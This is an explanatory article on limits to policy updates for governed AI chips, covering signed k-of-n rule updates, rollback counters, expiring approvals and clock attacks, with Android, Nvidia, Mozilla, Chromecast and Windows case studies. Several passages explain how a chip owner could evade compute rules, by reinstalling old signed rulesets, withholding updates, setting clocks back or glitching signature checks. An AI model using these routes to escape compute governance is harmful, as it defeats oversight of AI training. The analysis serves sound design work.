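# Limits on policy updates for governed AI chips: ratchets, expiry and rollback protection

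## What an update can do to a governed AI chip

A governed AI chip is an AI processor that carries rules about its own use and can block work that breaks them. A rule might cap the computing used to train one model. In most designs the rules can change after the sale. A government, or several acting together, approves new software, and the chip then enforces whatever rules that software contains. Limits on policy updates restrict what such changes can do. They matter because whoever can update a chip may also be able to shut it down remotely.

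### Accelerators, firmware and signatures

An AI accelerator is a chip that does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, with many calculations running in parallel. Training a leading model takes a building full of these chips. Meta, for example, trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 accelerators from the American designer Nvidia (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). That scale makes chips attractive to regulators. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that such facilities are hard to hide, that governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and that the number of operations is a measurable but rough indicator of what a model can do.

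Accelerators, like most electronics, run firmware. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a short guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes firmware as software that provides "low-level control for the device's hardware" and stays in memory when the power goes off. Petrie and Aarne cite reports of 10 to 40 small processor cores on each Nvidia accelerator for management and security tasks, and some of these cores can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Whoever writes the firmware can therefore control much of what the rest of the chip does.

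For that reason manufacturers use digital signatures to control which firmware their devices run. The manufacturer keeps a secret number, the private key, and puts a matching public key in the device. To sign a file, the manufacturer runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and combines the fingerprint with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the holder of the private key and that the file has not changed since it was signed.

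Secure boot applies this check every time a device starts. According to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, a hardware component called the root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, and each later piece must pass its own check before it runs. The H100 already works this way, according to Ansari, using keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. An attacker with physical access to a chip can still swap the firmware and jolt the supply voltage at the instant of the signature test, which may make the test wrongly pass if the chip has no defences against this.

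Attestation uses the same mathematics in the other direction, with the chip using its own private key to sign a statement about itself, such as which firmware version it is running. An outsider with the matching public key can rely on the statement without visiting the data centre, so long as nobody has extracted the private key.

### The guarantee processor

The most developed plan for governing chips with these tools is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan. It is the first part of a three-part report for ARIA, a British government research funder, and Petrie and Aarne's technical study is the second. The plan adds two things to an accelerator.

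One is a guarantee processor, a small secure processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Data and instructions pass through it on their way in and out, so it can encrypt, log or block them. Roughly, a cap on training would work by having each guarantee processor tally the operations on its own chip. When results move to another chip, the tally goes with them, itemized by source, so the receiving guarantee processor can add up everything that contributed to a result without counting any of it twice. If a further step would take the total past the cap, the guarantee processor blocks that step.

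The other is a tamper-resistant enclosure around both processors. Sensors in its walls, such as a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical resistance changes when cut, detect a break-in and trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. If the aim is only to verify what an owner has done, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering may be enough. If the rules must also bind the owner in future, the chip has to stop working permanently before an intruder can disable them. Petrie and Aarne consider doing this with surges from charged capacitors, one-time electrical links or a reactive powder on the chip's surface. Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct circuit entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely, which means that a rule update could halt a chip but, by design, could not destroy it.

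All of this is a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is far from the full system. Ansari rates flexHEG as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype, and rates a related idea, requiring several parties' cryptographic approval to start a training run, as speculative. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) still described enforcement mechanisms in this field as largely policy proposals.

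A governed chip's rules may need to change after it is sold. The computing that goes into leading models has doubled about every six months, by Ansari's account, so a cap that looks sensible at the sale can be obsolete before the chip wears out. Firmware also has bugs that somebody has to be able to fix. The early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that decision-makers have "maximum flexibility" without any change to the hardware. A chip with fixed rules would, however, be simpler and would worry its buyers less.

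### What the chip checks before it accepts new rules

Suppose a company owns a data centre full of flexHEG chips, and three approvers, A, B and C, control the rules on them. The approvers could be states or blocs of states. The current ruleset caps every training run at 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. At a peak rate of about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second each, 16,000 H100s would need a little over five weeks to reach the cap, and longer in practice. The ruleset has an update lifetime of three months, after which it lapses unless the approvers replace or extend it. A new ruleset needs all three signatures. This arrangement follows the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part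 of the flexHEG report.

The general name for this kind of authorization is k-of-n approval: an update counts as authorized when at least k of n named approvers have signed it. In the example k and n are both three. Petrie and Aarne give the check as a short program, which runs like this:

1. The guarantee processor computes the hash of the new firmware file.
2. It opens an empty list for the names of approvers whose signatures pass.
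3. It takes the signatures that came with the file one at a time. It skips any from a party outside the chip's own list of approvers, and any from an approver who has already passed, so A cannot sign three times over.
4. For each remaining signature it looks up that approver's public key and tests the signature against the hash. If the test succeeds, the approver's name goes on the list.
5. Once the list holds k names, the processor accepts the update. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

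This procedure uses the file's content only to compute a hash, which doesn't reveal what the rules are. A file that raises the cap to 10^27 and a file that lowers it to zero each produce a 256-bit hash that looks random, and three valid signatures will put either file in force. No step compares the new rules with the old ones or checks a date or version number, so last year's firmware, with its three genuine signatures, would pass again tomorrow. Petrie and Aarne address this separately by asking for a guarantee processor that also has protection against older versions.

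A, B and C could sign a ruleset that cuts the cap from 10^26 to 10^24, which would end most frontier training on the company's chips. They could also require regular reports. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes, as one of three starting rules for governed hardware, that chips attest their compliance at regular intervals to a licensing or oversight authority, and the check above would accept that rule like any other. They could sign a ruleset that permits nothing, which would stop the chip. They could also target one country without naming it. Aarne and Petrie describe a ruleset that throttles a type of chip or model used mainly by one state.

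An update can also change the list of approvers. Petrie and Aarne present this as a useful feature, since parties to an agreement may come and go. But if k is two instead of three, A and B can sign an update that removes C from the list. C then has no say in any later update, including one that might restore its key. With k at three, C would have to sign its own removal. The choice of k therefore protects the approvers from one another. Aarne and Petrie favour unanimity among a small group for this reason, though they admit that the approver most tolerant of risk would then decide how strict the rules can get. Unanimity does much less for the company that owns the chips, because the company is not an approver and the signature requirement does not protect it if A, B and C agree.

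Petrie and Aarne suggest one refinement that depends on what an update changes. Changing a number within a set range might need a modest majority of approvers, and rewriting the whole system a larger one. In the example, two signatures might be enough to move the cap anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27. This would limit what two approvers could do alone, but a full update with all three signatures could still replace the range.

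The obvious remedy is for the chip to check an update's rules as well as its signatures. David Dalrymple, who had the original idea for flexHEG, wanted rulesets to restrict later rulesets, so that no update could ever add, for example, a requirement to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions of flexHEG most likely could not do this. Somebody would have to devise a formal language for rules and use it to define "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely. A bottom layer of firmware would then have to enforce those definitions, and it would have to be right the first time because nobody could ever update it. They add that even if the technique worked, the people with the power to set the rules might refuse to limit that power.

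### Refusal and compulsion

Signatures leave a problem with two halves, one on the owner's side and one on the authority's.

If A, B and C sign a new cap of 10^25 but installation is voluntary, the company that owns the chips can leave the update uninstalled and go on training up to 10^26. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are fine where the chips only attest to how their owner uses them, because the attestation shows which set of guarantees it refers to. But voluntary updates are useless for enforcement. An owner might also install the new version, attest to it, and then quietly go back to the old one. Aarne and Petrie describe another problem, which can arise even if rollback is blocked. A state could delay the update on its own chips until its rivals have installed theirs, and would then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid.

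A forced update, one that the owner must install for the chip to keep working fully, addresses all this by setting a deadline. The deadline is necessary because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. As Petrie and colleagues observe, the only reliable off-switch is therefore a permission that expires. If the permission lasts three months, the company can keep the old cap for three months at most.

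The same deadline also gives the approvers power over the company. Its chips need a fresh file from A, B and C every three months, so the company must accept whatever rules that file contains or let the chips lock. The approvers can also lock the chips by sending no file. Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules could "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices". Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political, because it concentrates leverage in a way that many states will not accept.

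Forcing owners to accept updates stops them from evading new rules, but it is also what makes updates dangerous. Petrie and colleagues lean towards giving up forced updates. They suggest that the best way to keep to the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is to use the chips only for verification, perhaps with binding commitments (rules that owners place on their own chips and cannot remove for a fixed period). This would protect owners, but it would also remove the ability to impose a new rule on an owner who does not want it, which for some governments would be the purpose of the system.

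Designers who want to keep some of that ability can use four kinds of limit, some aimed at the owner and some at the approvers. A rollback counter is a stored number that can only rise, and the device runs no software older than the version it records. An expiry date on the ruleset or on an operating licence (a signed permission for the chip to run for a limited time or amount of use) makes an approval lapse unless somebody renews it. A ratchet lets rules change in one direction only, so each new ruleset must allow everything the old one allowed or, in the opposite version, forbid everything the old one forbade. A baseline ruleset is a permanently approved minimum of computing. The chip falls back to it when its ruleset or licence lapses, and no later update can take it away.

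## Before 2024: devices that refuse older software

A digital signature does not expire by itself, so the company in the example could undo a stricter ruleset without forging anything. If A, B and C lower the cap from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the company only has to keep a copy of the old file and reinstall it.

Makers of phones and computers faced this problem long before anyone proposed rules for AI chips, because old software contains known bugs. Google's *Use Verified Boot*, a guide for companies that build Android devices, explains that someone who briefly controls a phone could install an older, more vulnerable version of Android and use its flaws to keep control permanently. A completely secure update process would not prevent this, because the older version is genuine. Nvidia gives the same reason in its documentation for car computers. Obsolete programs once had valid credentials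 and still pass secure boot, so the device must check their version separately.

If a manufacturer instead cancelled the key that signed the faulty version, it would also disable every good version signed with that key and, on a governed chip, cut off an approver who had done nothing wrong. A rollback counter can block an older version and still accept a newer one signed with the same key. Google's *9.10. Device Integrity*, a section of the rules for Android-compatible devices, requires rollback protection for the storage areas that hold Android itself. Nvidia calls the technique ratcheting, though the ratchets later proposed for governed chips limit what rules may contain, not which version may run.

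### The procedure

Each firmware file contains a number v, its security version. The number sits inside the part of the file that the signature covers, so anyone who alters it breaks the signature. The device stores a second number c, the lowest security version it will run. Google's *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, the code and documentation for the start-up check on Android devices, sets out a procedure that comes down to four steps:

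1. The device checks the file's signature. If the signature is invalid, the device does not run the file.
2. It compares v with c. If v is smaller than c, it does not run the file.
3. Otherwise it starts the new software.
4. Once the new software has proved that it works, the device sets c to the larger of c and v.

A file runs only if its signature is valid and its version v is at least the counter c. The device then sets c to max(c, v), so the counter never falls. Because v can equal c, an owner can reinstall the current version.

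Android devices can hold several such counters, one for each separately updated part of the system, and they reject software if any of its numbers is lower than the stored one. In Google's example, one copy of the system has the numbers 42 and 101 and a newer copy has 43 and 103. Once a phone has stored 43 and 103, it will reject the older copy. It would also reject a copy numbered 44 and 101, because the second number is too low.

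The delay in step 4 protects the owner if an update fails. Many Android phones keep two copies of the system in separate areas called slots. An update goes into the spare slot, and if the new copy fails to start, the phone returns to the old one. If c rose as soon as the update arrived, the phone would reject the old copy even when the new one didn't work. Google therefore recommends raising c only after the new copy has been marked as successful, for example at the next restart. Suppose c is 7, the old copy has v = 7 and the new one has v = 8. Both copies can run during the trial. At the first restart after the new copy is marked as successful, c rises to 8 and the phone will no longer run the old copy.

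In its catalogue of threats to embedded devices, MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, compares two times at which a device can raise the counter. Raising it at the moment of the update prevents an attacker from returning to the old version, but also prevents the owner from undoing a faulty update. The device can instead wait for a secure message from a management service, which sends it after a period with no reported faults in the new version. Until then, the device can still return to the old version.

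Waiting is reasonable when the owner wants the bug fixed, but much riskier on a governed chip, whose owner may prefer the old rules. That owner could install version 8, attest to it, withhold the message and return to version 7 at any time. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), which presents a design for chips that need renewed licences, therefore calls for someone to verify that the counter has risen. Ideally the chip would report the counter's value in its attestation, because an outsider who knows only which version is running cannot tell which others the chip would still accept.

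### Security versions and ordinary versions

The number v is separate from the release number that users see. Google increases v when "security flaws are discovered and fixed", and it stays at zero if the manufacturer never sets it. A release that adds a feature or corrects a harmless bug can keep the previous release's v, and the owner can then switch back and forth between the two.

On a governed chip this convention would leave a gap, because a stricter rule is not a bug fix. Here is an invented history for the company's chips:

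| Firmware | Change | Security version v | Runs when c = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Cap of 10^26 operations | 1 | No |
| 1.1 | Faster networking, same cap | 1 | No |
| 1.2 | Fixes a flaw in the tally of operations, same cap | 2 | Yes |
| 1.3 | Cap lowered to 10^25 | 2 | Yes |

The company has installed 1.3 and its counter is at 2. It can't return to 1.0 or 1.1, but it can return to 1.2 and train up to 10^26 again. To prevent this, the approvers would have to give 1.3 a security version of 3, and raise it again for every later ruleset that tightens anything. A ruleset that only loosens the rules needs no increase, since the company gains nothing by going back to a stricter one.

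Governed chips might therefore use up increases much faster than phones do. Google's instructions for its Pixel phones mention two increases for the Pixel 6, which went on sale in late 2021. One came with Android 13 and the other in May 2025. An authority that revised its rules every few months would need several increases a year, and some devices cannot record many.

### Where to keep the number

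The counter is only useful if the owner cannot lower it. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place to store it because outsiders can usually write to such memory easily, as Petrie notes of a similar record. Having the chip sign the record would stop crude edits, but an owner could still save the whole signed record and restore it later, which is the same kind of rollback the counter is meant to prevent.

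One-time fuses solve this physically. Android Authority, a technology news site, describes how a phone permanently blows a microscopic fuse in its processor with a voltage spike. In the simplest counter, each increase blows one fuse, and c is the number of blown fuses. With 32 fuses, c starts at 0 and can rise 32 times over the device's life.

However a designer encodes the number, a counter that rises in use has to blow at least one more fuse for each increase, so N fuses can record at most N increases. By contrast, 32 ordinary bits can hold more than four billion different values. The counter cannot use ordinary binary because going from 1 to 2 changes 01 into 10, and the device would have to repair a blown fuse to return the last digit to 0. Nvidia does use binary for some fuses that it sets on its production line, where N fuses hold any number from 0 to 2^N − 1, but software cannot change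 those fuses.

In the running example, the approvers issue a ruleset every three months. If each one raised the counter, 32 fuses would last eight years, which is probably longer than the company would keep the chips. Monthly increases would use them up in two years and eight months. Petrie guesses that an existing AI chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, and a record of used licences could take up some of the same bits. A single signed file could also waste the remaining fuses. If c were 3 and the file had v = 32, the chip would blow the other 29 fuses at once. It could still install new software, but it could never again rule out an old version, because every later release would have to use the same security version.

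Replay-protected memory, a reserved part of a flash chip, avoids the shortage. It accepts a change only from a processor with the right secret key, and each change includes a running count so that nobody can record an old change and repeat it. Copperhead, which develops a security-focused version of Android, reports that Google's Pixel 2 keeps its rollback counter for the operating system there. Google's code treats the counter as a 64-bit number, which no realistic series of updates could exhaust. However, the memory would accept a smaller number from a processor with the key, so the counter only rises because the start-up code never writes a smaller one.

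Android lets an owner unlock a phone by confirming the choice on the device itself. Google requires the phone to erase all the owner's data and reset its rollback counters to zero. The phone then starts even software that fails the signature or version check, and it shows a warning each time. A governed chip could not offer anything similar, because unlocking it would free the owner from the rules.

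Some manufacturers put the check in a separate security chip. Nvidia (2024) describes one such chip, the CEC, in its product brief for the H100 NVL, a card with an H100-generation processor. The CEC authenticates the processor's firmware before the processor can start from it, and also implements rollback protection. At one point Nvidia could not get enough of these chips. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, a notice to customers, announced versions of the A100 and five other cards without the part. Those cards kept rollback protection, because the main processor has its own root of trust, but they lost firmware attestation and the ability to revoke keys. An A100 without the CEC might therefore refuse old firmware but be unable to prove to an outsider that it does.

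All three arrangements depend on the number never decreasing. This has failed in practice often enough that MITRE's *Firmware Update Rollbacks Allowed* cites a standard category for the fault, in which someone can change a security version number in hardware to an older value. On a device with this fault, the owner can still run anything the manufacturer ever signed, even if steps 1 to 4 all work correctly.

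### What the owner loses

A counter applies the same limit whether the reason for going back to older software is dangerous or harmless. An update may drain the battery, break a program or remove a feature that the owner liked, and Android Authority calls the ability to downgrade the owner's "safety net" when this happens. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), which cover protecting the basic firmware of computers, also call for systems to recover from attacks "rapidly and securely" as well as block and detect them. The obvious way to recover is to restore an earlier copy, but a counter limits which earlier copies will start.

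Google's Pixel phones are the best-documented case. In May 2025 Google warned owners of the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 series that the month's update would raise the minimum version of the bootloader, the program that starts Android. Once updated, these phones could not run older builds of Android 15. Google did the same with the Pixel 10 series a year later, according to 9to5Google's *Pixel 10’s May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026).

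In both years, the spare slot still held an older bootloader after the update, which the phone would now reject. If the owner then installed a build that failed to start, the phone would try the spare slot as usual and end up unable to start at all. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* tells owners to install the new version a second time so that both slots have a usable copy. 9to5Google expected no effect on the average customer, who rarely goes back a version, but saw a real risk for developers, who do so when testing software. It wished that Google would give developers tools to recover phones that no longer start.

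The evidence on OnePlus, a Chinese phone maker, is less clear. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) relayed a hobbyist site's report that new software for the OnePlus 13 and 15 blew a fuse on installation. According to the report, installing older software afterwards could leave the phone dead, and only a new motherboard would reset the fuse count. Eight days later, Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026) carried OnePlus's reply that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update. The statement confirmed that the change also applied to the software on its phones outside China, but did not mention fuses.

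The two accounts look contradictory because a blown fuse is permanent and a pause is temporary. They would be consistent if OnePlus reissued the old software with a higher security version. MITRE describes this option, in which a vendor repackages old firmware under a new version number where a counter stops users from going back. DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!*, the hobbyist report behind the story, later added that the company had started to release downgrade packages again, but it did not establish how they got past the counter.

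Likewise, on a governed chip, approvers A, B and C could restore the 10^26 cap at any time by signing the old rules again as version 9. The company could not restore it alone, even though it has a file with three genuine signatures for that cap. The counter also limits the approvers, because they need new signatures to return to the old rules. If A and B come to regret the lower cap but C does not, C can keep it in place by refusing to sign. Without a counter, the old file would still work despite C's refusal.

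The counter also makes a harmful update worse for the owner than it would be with a signature check alone. If version 9 lowered the cap to zero, a chip that had accepted it could not return to any of the more generous rulesets the approvers had signed before. A later proposal reduces this problem by exempting one permanent fallback version from rollback protection, so that a chip may always run it.

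An update can be both justified and unwelcome, as Pixel 6a owners found in 2025. According to Google's *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025), some of these phones were at risk of overheating. From 8 July, Google sent every Pixel 6a a mandatory update that reduced battery capacity and charging performance on the affected phones after 400 charge cycles. It offered eligible owners a free replacement battery or other support. Shortly before the release, 9to5Google's *Google removes Pixel 6a factory images prior to mandatory battery update* reported that Google had taken down all of the phone's older software.

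The removal of old downloads was probably a bigger obstacle than the counter for a Pixel 6a owner who wanted the old battery behaviour back. The counter had risen in May, before the battery update, so it blocked only software from before May. Removing the downloads blocked the versions released between then and the battery update, at least for owners who had not kept copies. 9to5Google's *Google removes old Pixel 4a updates after battery patch* (2025) reported that Google had also removed downloads for the Pixel 4a in January 2025, after a similar battery patch. A company with a data centre full of governed chips could easily keep a copy of an old ruleset, so taking files offline would achieve little and the approvers would need the counter.

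### What existing AI chips have

AI chips already have some of these mechanisms. Nvidia says it added firmware revocation over the two chip generations before Hopper, the H100's generation, and a root of trust on the processor itself with Hopper. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes that root of trust in Hopper and in the next generation, Blackwell. A dedicated security processor starts from code in permanent memory, which no update can change, and must establish the chain of checks before any other firmware may run.

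Petrie relies on the H100 NVL brief to argue that rules delivered as firmware could work on existing chips. Rollback protection needs secure, lasting memory to store the minimum allowed firmware version, so Petrie reasons that a card with rollback protection must have such memory. Nvidia could raise the minimum version on new chips in the factory, and owners of older chips could raise it when they installed the new firmware. Otherwise, an owner could escape the rules by loading firmware released before them. Petrie admits that public documentation is limited and that nobody outside Nvidia knows how much secure memory an H100 has left.

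A product brief does not prove that the protection works or that Nvidia uses it often, and Nvidia's documents for server operators give mixed evidence. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* covers confidential computing, a mode that shields data from the server's operator while the chip processes it. For this mode, the matrix lists downgrading Hopper server-board firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". That might mean that a counter blocks the older version, or only that Nvidia will not help if something goes wrong. The *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, which covers Nvidia's own servers, has a section on forcing a firmware downgrade. The two documents are consistent if the permitted downgrades stay within one security version or concern other parts of the server.

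The counter would also have to withstand a determined owner, who could attack the chip physically. Corsec, a firm that helped with the certification, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 met the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment at Level 2, the second of four levels. The physical requirements at that level are about showing evidence of tampering, not resisting it. Petrie accepts that firmware rules on current hardware would be open to physical attack, but expects such attacks to need costly equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume a stronger opponent, a state with ample resources, and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against it. Their warning is more relevant to an agreement between governments,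 while Petrie's estimate is more relevant to a smuggler or an ordinary company.

Even a perfect counter can't block a release until it receives a higher number. Petrie points out that any signed release at or above the stored minimum remains usable, so a chip that never gets the next update can keep running a flawed release indefinitely. An owner can therefore keep the counter from advancing by not installing a stricter ruleset.

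## Before 2024: software approvals that expire

An outsider who controls the connection between a device and its update server can also keep the device on old software. The outsider answers every request with the server's last genuine reply, which passes both the signature and version checks.

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) called this a freeze attack. It gives the attacker time to exploit flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. A device cannot prevent someone from cutting it off completely, but Samuel and colleagues argued that it should notice when it is sent an old reply again. They examined more than a dozen update systems and found none that used signed files to prove that update information was recent. Most relied on an encrypted connection to the server instead. The systems for Ubuntu, CentOS and Slackware,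 three versions of Linux, had no protection against a freeze attack.

### Signatures with short lives

Samuel and colleagues responded with The Update Framework (TUF), a free design that software makers can build into their own update systems. The *Security* page on the project's website gives the principle behind the design, that trust "should expire if it is not renewed".

Before a TUF device downloads any software, it checks a set of small signed files that describe what is available. The targets file lists the software, with a hash of each item. The snapshot file lists the current version of the targets file, and the timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. A root file lists the keys that may sign the others. All of these files expire, but the timestamp file expires soonest by far, and an automatic process keeps signing new ones. The device downloads the timestamp file first. It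 accepts the file only if the signature is valid, the file is no older than the last one the device accepted, and the file has not expired.

Suppose a software maker signs a new timestamp at 09:00 every day and each one is valid for 48 hours. An attacker controls a device's connection from 2 March.

| Time | Event | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:00 | The maker signs a timestamp for version 7, valid until 09:00 on 3 March | |
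| 2 March, 09:00 | The maker releases version 8, which fixes a flaw, and signs a new timestamp. The attacker withholds both | |
| 2 March, 12:00 | The device asks for updates and the attacker sends the timestamp of 1 March | Accepts the file and stays on version 7 |
| 3 March, 12:00 | The device asks again and the attacker sends the same file | Rejects the file, which expired three hours ago, and warns of a possible freeze attack |

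In this case, the attacker could hide version 8 for 24 hours, and could never hide a release for longer than the 48-hour life of a timestamp. The device still can't get version 8 while the attacker blocks it, but now somebody can find out why. The stated goal of The Update Framework's specification is only that an attacker cannot keep sending "the same, outdated metadata without the client being aware of the problem". The project still maintains the specification, and in January Cappos and Pühringer (2026), in *Update TUF threshold information and editor details*, issued version 1.0.34, which states that the required number of signatures must be at least one.

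A shorter life would shorten the freeze but leave less time to repair a fault in the signing service. If the service in the example broke down after signing on 1 March, it would miss its next signature at 09:00 on 2 March. Its engineers would then have 24 hours before devices started raising false alarms. Samuel and colleagues advise giving a timestamp a life of at least one to two days where servers copy files from one another once a day. They suggest that the snapshot and targets files last about as long as the usual gap between releases. The root file can last several years, because every use of its keys exposes them to some risk of theft.

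The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is usually kept on a computer connected to the internet. A thief could use it to sign fresh timestamps for an old snapshot, but the freeze would end when that snapshot expired. An attacker who can withhold updates can also withhold a message cancelling the stolen key, but the snapshot would still expire.

Some practitioners doubt that all this signing is worth the trouble. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign open-source software, calls it "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. That view is reasonable for an ordinary computer, where an attacker has to take over the connection and keep control of it, but much less so for a governed chip, because the likely attacker is the owner, who already controls the connection.

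At expiry, a TUF device raises an alarm but keeps running its old software, and the specification leaves any further response to the software's developers. The owner of a governed chip would ignore the alarm, so expiry has to lock or restrict the chip, like the deadline on a forced update. Suppose approvers A, B and C sign the company's ruleset on 1 January 2027 with an update lifetime of three months, and on 10 January they sign a stricter one that lowers the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The company can keep the stricter file away from its chips, but the old ruleset lapses on 1 April, so the company gains 81 days under the old cap. At the chips' peak speed, that is enough time for two more training runs at that cap, though in practice the company might manage only one.

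### The clock

An expiry check compares the date in a file with the date on the device's clock. The signature protects the date in the file but not the clock. If the attacker in the example could hold the device's clock at 2 March, the device would accept the timestamp of 1 March indefinitely. Samuel and colleagues warn that a system may be unable to detect a freeze if an attacker can alter its clock.

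A device that doesn't have a reliable time can also reject valid files. The developers of Fuchsia, a Google operating system, described how this could happen. Until a Fuchsia device gets the correct time from a network or a built-in clock, it uses a "backstop" time, roughly the date when Google built its software, which may be months in the past. To fetch an update, the device has to check the server's certificate, a signed statement that links a public key to its holder between two dates. If the certificate's start date is later than the backstop time, the device treats the certificate as not yet valid and rejects it. A device that can never correct its clock "will be stuck and never update again".

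The developers considered making devices wait for the correct time, but decided that this would make updates less reliable for little gain in security. They proposed checking certificates against the backstop even when the device knows the real time, and accepting those that appear to start in the future. A device may therefore accept an expired certificate if it was still valid at the backstop date. The developers thought the risk was small because secure boot and rollback protection would still reject a malicious or outdated build. Neither check would help on a governed chip, because the owner wants to keep running the build already installed, which passes both.

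A backstop limits how far back anyone can turn the clock. A governed chip could store the latest date it has seen in any signed file and refuse to set its clock any earlier, much as a rollback counter does with versions. But an owner could keep that date from advancing by withholding new files. The chip could instead ask a time server to sign the current time together with a random number the chip has just chosen, so that the owner could not reuse an old answer. The owner could still block or delay the answer, so the chip would have to stop work if none came in time. One design from 2024 measures each licence in the chip's own clock cycles instead of using dates.

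### Lapses that stopped products working

Mozilla requires a signature on every add-on, a small program that adds a feature to its Firefox browser. Every few years, Mozilla uses a root key, which it keeps offline, to sign an intermediate certificate, which it then uses to sign a separate certificate for each add-on. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), the intermediate certificate expired just after 01:00 UTC on 4 May 2019. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on it. Firefox checks add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the add-ons failed gradually over the following day. Mozilla's later analysis, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019), reports that the outage affected millions of users.

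Mozilla knew when the certificate would expire, and Saint-Andre and Miller found that it had already generated a replacement. The teams that produced the signatures believed that Firefox did not check the dates of signing certificates. The teams that wrote the browser's check knew that it skipped the dates on individual add-ons' certificates, but might not have realized that it still checked the dates on the intermediate certificate. Nobody had tested what would happen when that certificate expired. Engadget's *Firefox disabled all add-ons because a certificate expired (updated)* (2019) reported that the same thing had almost happened three years earlier.

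Signing every add-on again would have taken too long, so Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, which made the existing signatures valid again. An engineer had to drive to the secure site that held the root key, and each failed attempt added an hour or two of testing. Mozilla began sending out the fix in less than nine hours, and most users had it six to twelve hours after that.

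The browser had kept working, so Mozilla could deliver the repair through it, using a system built for research studies. That system did not reach people who had turned off studies, used Firefox on Android or had very old versions. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored. The Ubuntu bug report *All plugins disabled due to expired cert* (2019) noted that turning the computer's clock back allowed new add-ons to install, but did not restore those Firefox had already disabled.

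Google had a similar failure in 2025 with two older devices: the Chromecast Audio and the second-generation Chromecast, which plays video from a phone on a television. Thomson (2025) reported in The Register that an intermediate certificate authority for the devices expired at 16:44 UTC on 9 March, after ten years. PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?* (2025) reported that every device of both models stopped working properly.

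Google (2025) posted its progress on a support forum. It had found the cause by 11 March, started sending out new firmware on 13 March and announced on 17 March that it had fixed the problem. Owners who had reset their devices to factory settings had to wait longer. A reset device must be set up again from a phone before it can go online, and that setup now failed, so these devices could not download the new firmware. Google had to change its phone app as well, and the new version reached all users on 20 March, 11 days after the failure.

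At least one owner reported a quicker fix on the Google Nest Community (2025) forum: after they set their phone's date back to 8 March and added the Chromecast again, it updated itself. This was harmless, but the owner of a governed chip could use the same trick to keep an expired ruleset in force if the chip got the date from equipment the owner controls.

### Lapses that stopped only updates

Windows computers rely on certificates for secure boot, and the set Microsoft issued in 2011 expired in 2026. Windows Latest's *Microsoft reveals how to verify Windows 11's Secure Boot update* (2026) said the certificate for updates to the list of forbidden start-up programs was due to expire on 24 June. Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) gave 19 October as the date for the last of the set. Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot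 de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that all four had expired by 24 October.

Microsoft had replacements ready in time, from 2023, and was installing them on most computers automatically. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explained in February that a computer without the replacements would still start normally and install ordinary Windows updates, but would no longer receive fixes for the software that runs before Windows, or additions to the forbidden list. Some computers also need new firmware from their manufacturer, which may provide it only for models it still supports.

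Microsoft uses the forbidden list to block start-up programs with known flaws. Windows Latest gives the example of BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023 that exploited older Windows start-up programs to get past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 systems. A computer with only the 2011 certificate accepts additions to the list only if Microsoft signs them with the 2011 key. Once that key has expired, the list stops growing and the computer will keep accepting any program whose flaws are discovered later, much as it would under a freeze attack.

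This is better for a home user than a computer that won't start. But the owner of a governed chip would benefit from doing nothing, because the old rules would stay in force and the approvers would lose the means to change them.

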